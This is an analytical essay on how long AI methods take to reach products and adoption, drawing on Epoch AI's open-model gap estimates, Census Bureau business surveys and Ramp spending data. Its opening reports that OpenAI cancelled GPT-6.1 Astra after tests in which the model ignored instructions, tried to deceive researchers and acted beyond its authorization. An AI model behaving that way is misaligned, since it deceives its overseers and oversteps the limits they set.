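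Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled it after internal tests in which the model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's milder explanation, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers got an improved Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended October date.

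A list of released models would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, a small case of survivorship bias. It would also miss delays that occur before a model is finished. Bloomberg reports, for example, that OpenAI briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

A few weeks of safety testing add little to a five-year lag between a method and a product, but if lags approach zero, testing sets the minimum. That minimum could rise. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

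### How soon rivals catch up

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months. Its similar estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

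The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples, a generous rule. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap lengthens to six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

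Epoch AI's gap of four to seven months is far shorter than the 3.4 years that Agarwal and Gort found for products introduced in 1967–86. But Agarwal and Gort measured the time until many competitors entered a market, whereas a single open model can close Epoch AI's gap. That model has to match the leader's performance, though, which a new competitor in pumps or televisions did not have to do. Closed competitors, such as Anthropic and Google, may catch up with OpenAI sooner than open models do. Epoch AI's method avoids right truncation, because if no open model matches a new leader, the gap keeps growing instead of dropping out of the average.

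None of this directly concerns how long a method takes to reach a product. But a short gap gives companies a reason to hurry, because a firm that delays a model for six months for safety testing may find that a free alternative of similar quality is already available when it launches.

### From release to use by firms

ChatGPT had users almost everywhere within days of its release, but firms have been slower to adopt AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the latest results, collected between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

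That was slightly below the previous survey's 24.6%, but the fall probably comes from a change in the question's wording. Because of a presidential order, the bureau began asking on 19 October about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly referred to as AI. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. IBTimes UK notes that no one has shown that the new name caused the uncertainty.

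An earlier change, in November 2025, matters more for the trend. Until then the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the old and new series separately. Under the old question, use rose from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% in September 2025, depending on firm size. Joining the two series would create a false jump in late 2025.

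Under the broader question, the share of all firms using AI grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept growing by the same number of percentage points each year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a technology more often does, it would reach half about a year sooner. That would be six or seven years after the launch of ChatGPT, within the one to 15 years that Mansfield found it took for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. The comparison is loose because his industries consisted mostly of large firms and because the bureau's question also covers older kinds of AI.

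AI use is much more common among large firms. Willison calculates that 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees used it by October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of firms in the information industry and about 14% in retail used AI in May.

AI adoption looks much faster when surveys count workers instead of firms. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. Allen notes that firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, so a survey that weights firms equally mostly describes small businesses.

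| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |

By Allen's figures, about 31% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. After almost four years, fewer than a quarter of firms were using any AI. Both are reasonable measures of the technology's spread, and a writer could use either to argue that adoption is fast or slow.

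Surveys of enthusiasts report still higher rates of AI use. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs business programme used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of small-business owners, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one.

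### Near-zero lags or slow deployment?

Some forecasters expect the lag between inventing an AI method and using it in a product to shrink almost to nothing. They reason that a company can deliver software to millions of people in a day, and that AI systems will increasingly do the research and engineering that used to take people years. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI company uses each new model in its own research before selling it, so the most important use begins as soon as the model exists.

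Some good recent evidence supports these forecasts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 reasoning model alongside the model itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, despite a cancelled release between them. InfoCity reports that the newer model scored 5.2% higher on the Agents' Last Exam test at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also rated it "high" for speeding up AI development, which suggests that the mechanism behind these forecasts is at least partly real.

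Most of these examples, though, are improvements to existing products, which Enos would have put in the beta phase, after the first commercial introduction. Companies can release new versions often even when a product that works differently takes a long time to arrive. Car makers, for example, brought out new models every year while neural-network driving was still decades from carrying paying passengers.

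Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption. They argue that a better model has little economic effect until people have built something reliable with it and organisations have changed how they work, and that this last step is limited by how quickly people and institutions change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and think AI's full economic effects will take decades.

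Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, which is modest for a technology that some people expect to do most office work.

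Spending is also very uneven. Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software, analyzed its customers' payment records in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Just 1% of these businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. The top 1% of spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee each month, while the median firm pays $16.32. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

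Neither source is enough to settle the question. The executives described a period that began in early 2023, when models were far weaker than in late 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample, and spending understates growth in use when prices are falling. Ramp found that total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October while the average price per unit of text fell by 21%. If that price cut applied to all the spending, the amount of text processed would have risen by almost 30% in a month. New uses can also spread quickly once they work. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of the classified spending in June to 13.3% in October.

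The two sides are mostly talking about different intervals, so they disagree less about lags than it might seem. OpenAI could release a model on the day it finishes training, and a hospital could still take ten years to reorganise around it. Their main disagreement is about whether AI can do the reorganising. If a system could join a company like a new remote employee, learn its procedures and ask for help when needed, other people would have to change little, and adoption could be much faster than it was for electricity or computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that somebody still has to check the system's work and take responsibility for its mistakes. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports them, since a model that exceeds its authority makes a bad employee. But OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months, which is faster than slow institutions usually act.

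### The two parts of an arrival date

Suppose someone wants to forecast when a future AI product will arrive, such as a system that can do any office job. The calculation has two terms:

years until arrival = years until the last missing invention + lag after that invention

The wait for a future product consists of the time until its last missing invention and the lag from that invention to the product. If the invention is ten years away, cutting the lag from four years to zero brings the product forward from 14 years away to ten. The argument that software ships instantly applies only to those four years, the smaller part of the wait. The argument that AI speeds up research is mainly about the time until the invention, and it needs its own evidence, because a record of short lags is not evidence of how long the inventions themselves will take.

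Long lags delay the product only if the key inventions are recent or have not been made yet. The table gives arrival years under different assumptions. The long lag is the 18 years that long short-term memory took to reach products, and the short lag is the four-year average for recent methods.

| Last key invention | No lag | Lag of 4 years | Lag of 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, popular from 1986 | 1986 | 1990 | 2004 |
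| Transformer, 2017 | 2017 | 2021 | 2035 |
| A method from 2024 | 2024 | 2028 | 2042 |
| Still missing, made in 2036 | 2036 | 2040 | 2054 |

Someone who thinks the transformer was the last invention needed can accept an 18-year lag and still expect the product by 2035, because nine of those years have already passed. Someone who thinks another breakthrough is needed, and expects it in 2036, must expect the product after 2035 even if there is no lag. Their disagreement has little to do with how quickly firms bring inventions to market.

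Forecasters can also easily count the same years twice. The 18 years for long short-term memory include a nine-year wait for another invention, the 2006 training method, without which the networks were much harder to use for speech. A forecaster who has already allowed time for every missing invention should add only the lag from the last of them, which is closer to the "later start" column in the table of AI methods. That column averages four years, compared with almost 11 from the first paper. However, its starting points are known only in hindsight, and it has the same truncation as the other columns.

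If lags were close to zero and no invention were missing, a system that can do any office job would already be on sale. No such system is on sale, so either lags are not close to zero or something is still missing, whether a new method or much more computing power. Anyone who expects near-zero lags therefore has to estimate how long whatever is missing will take to arrive.
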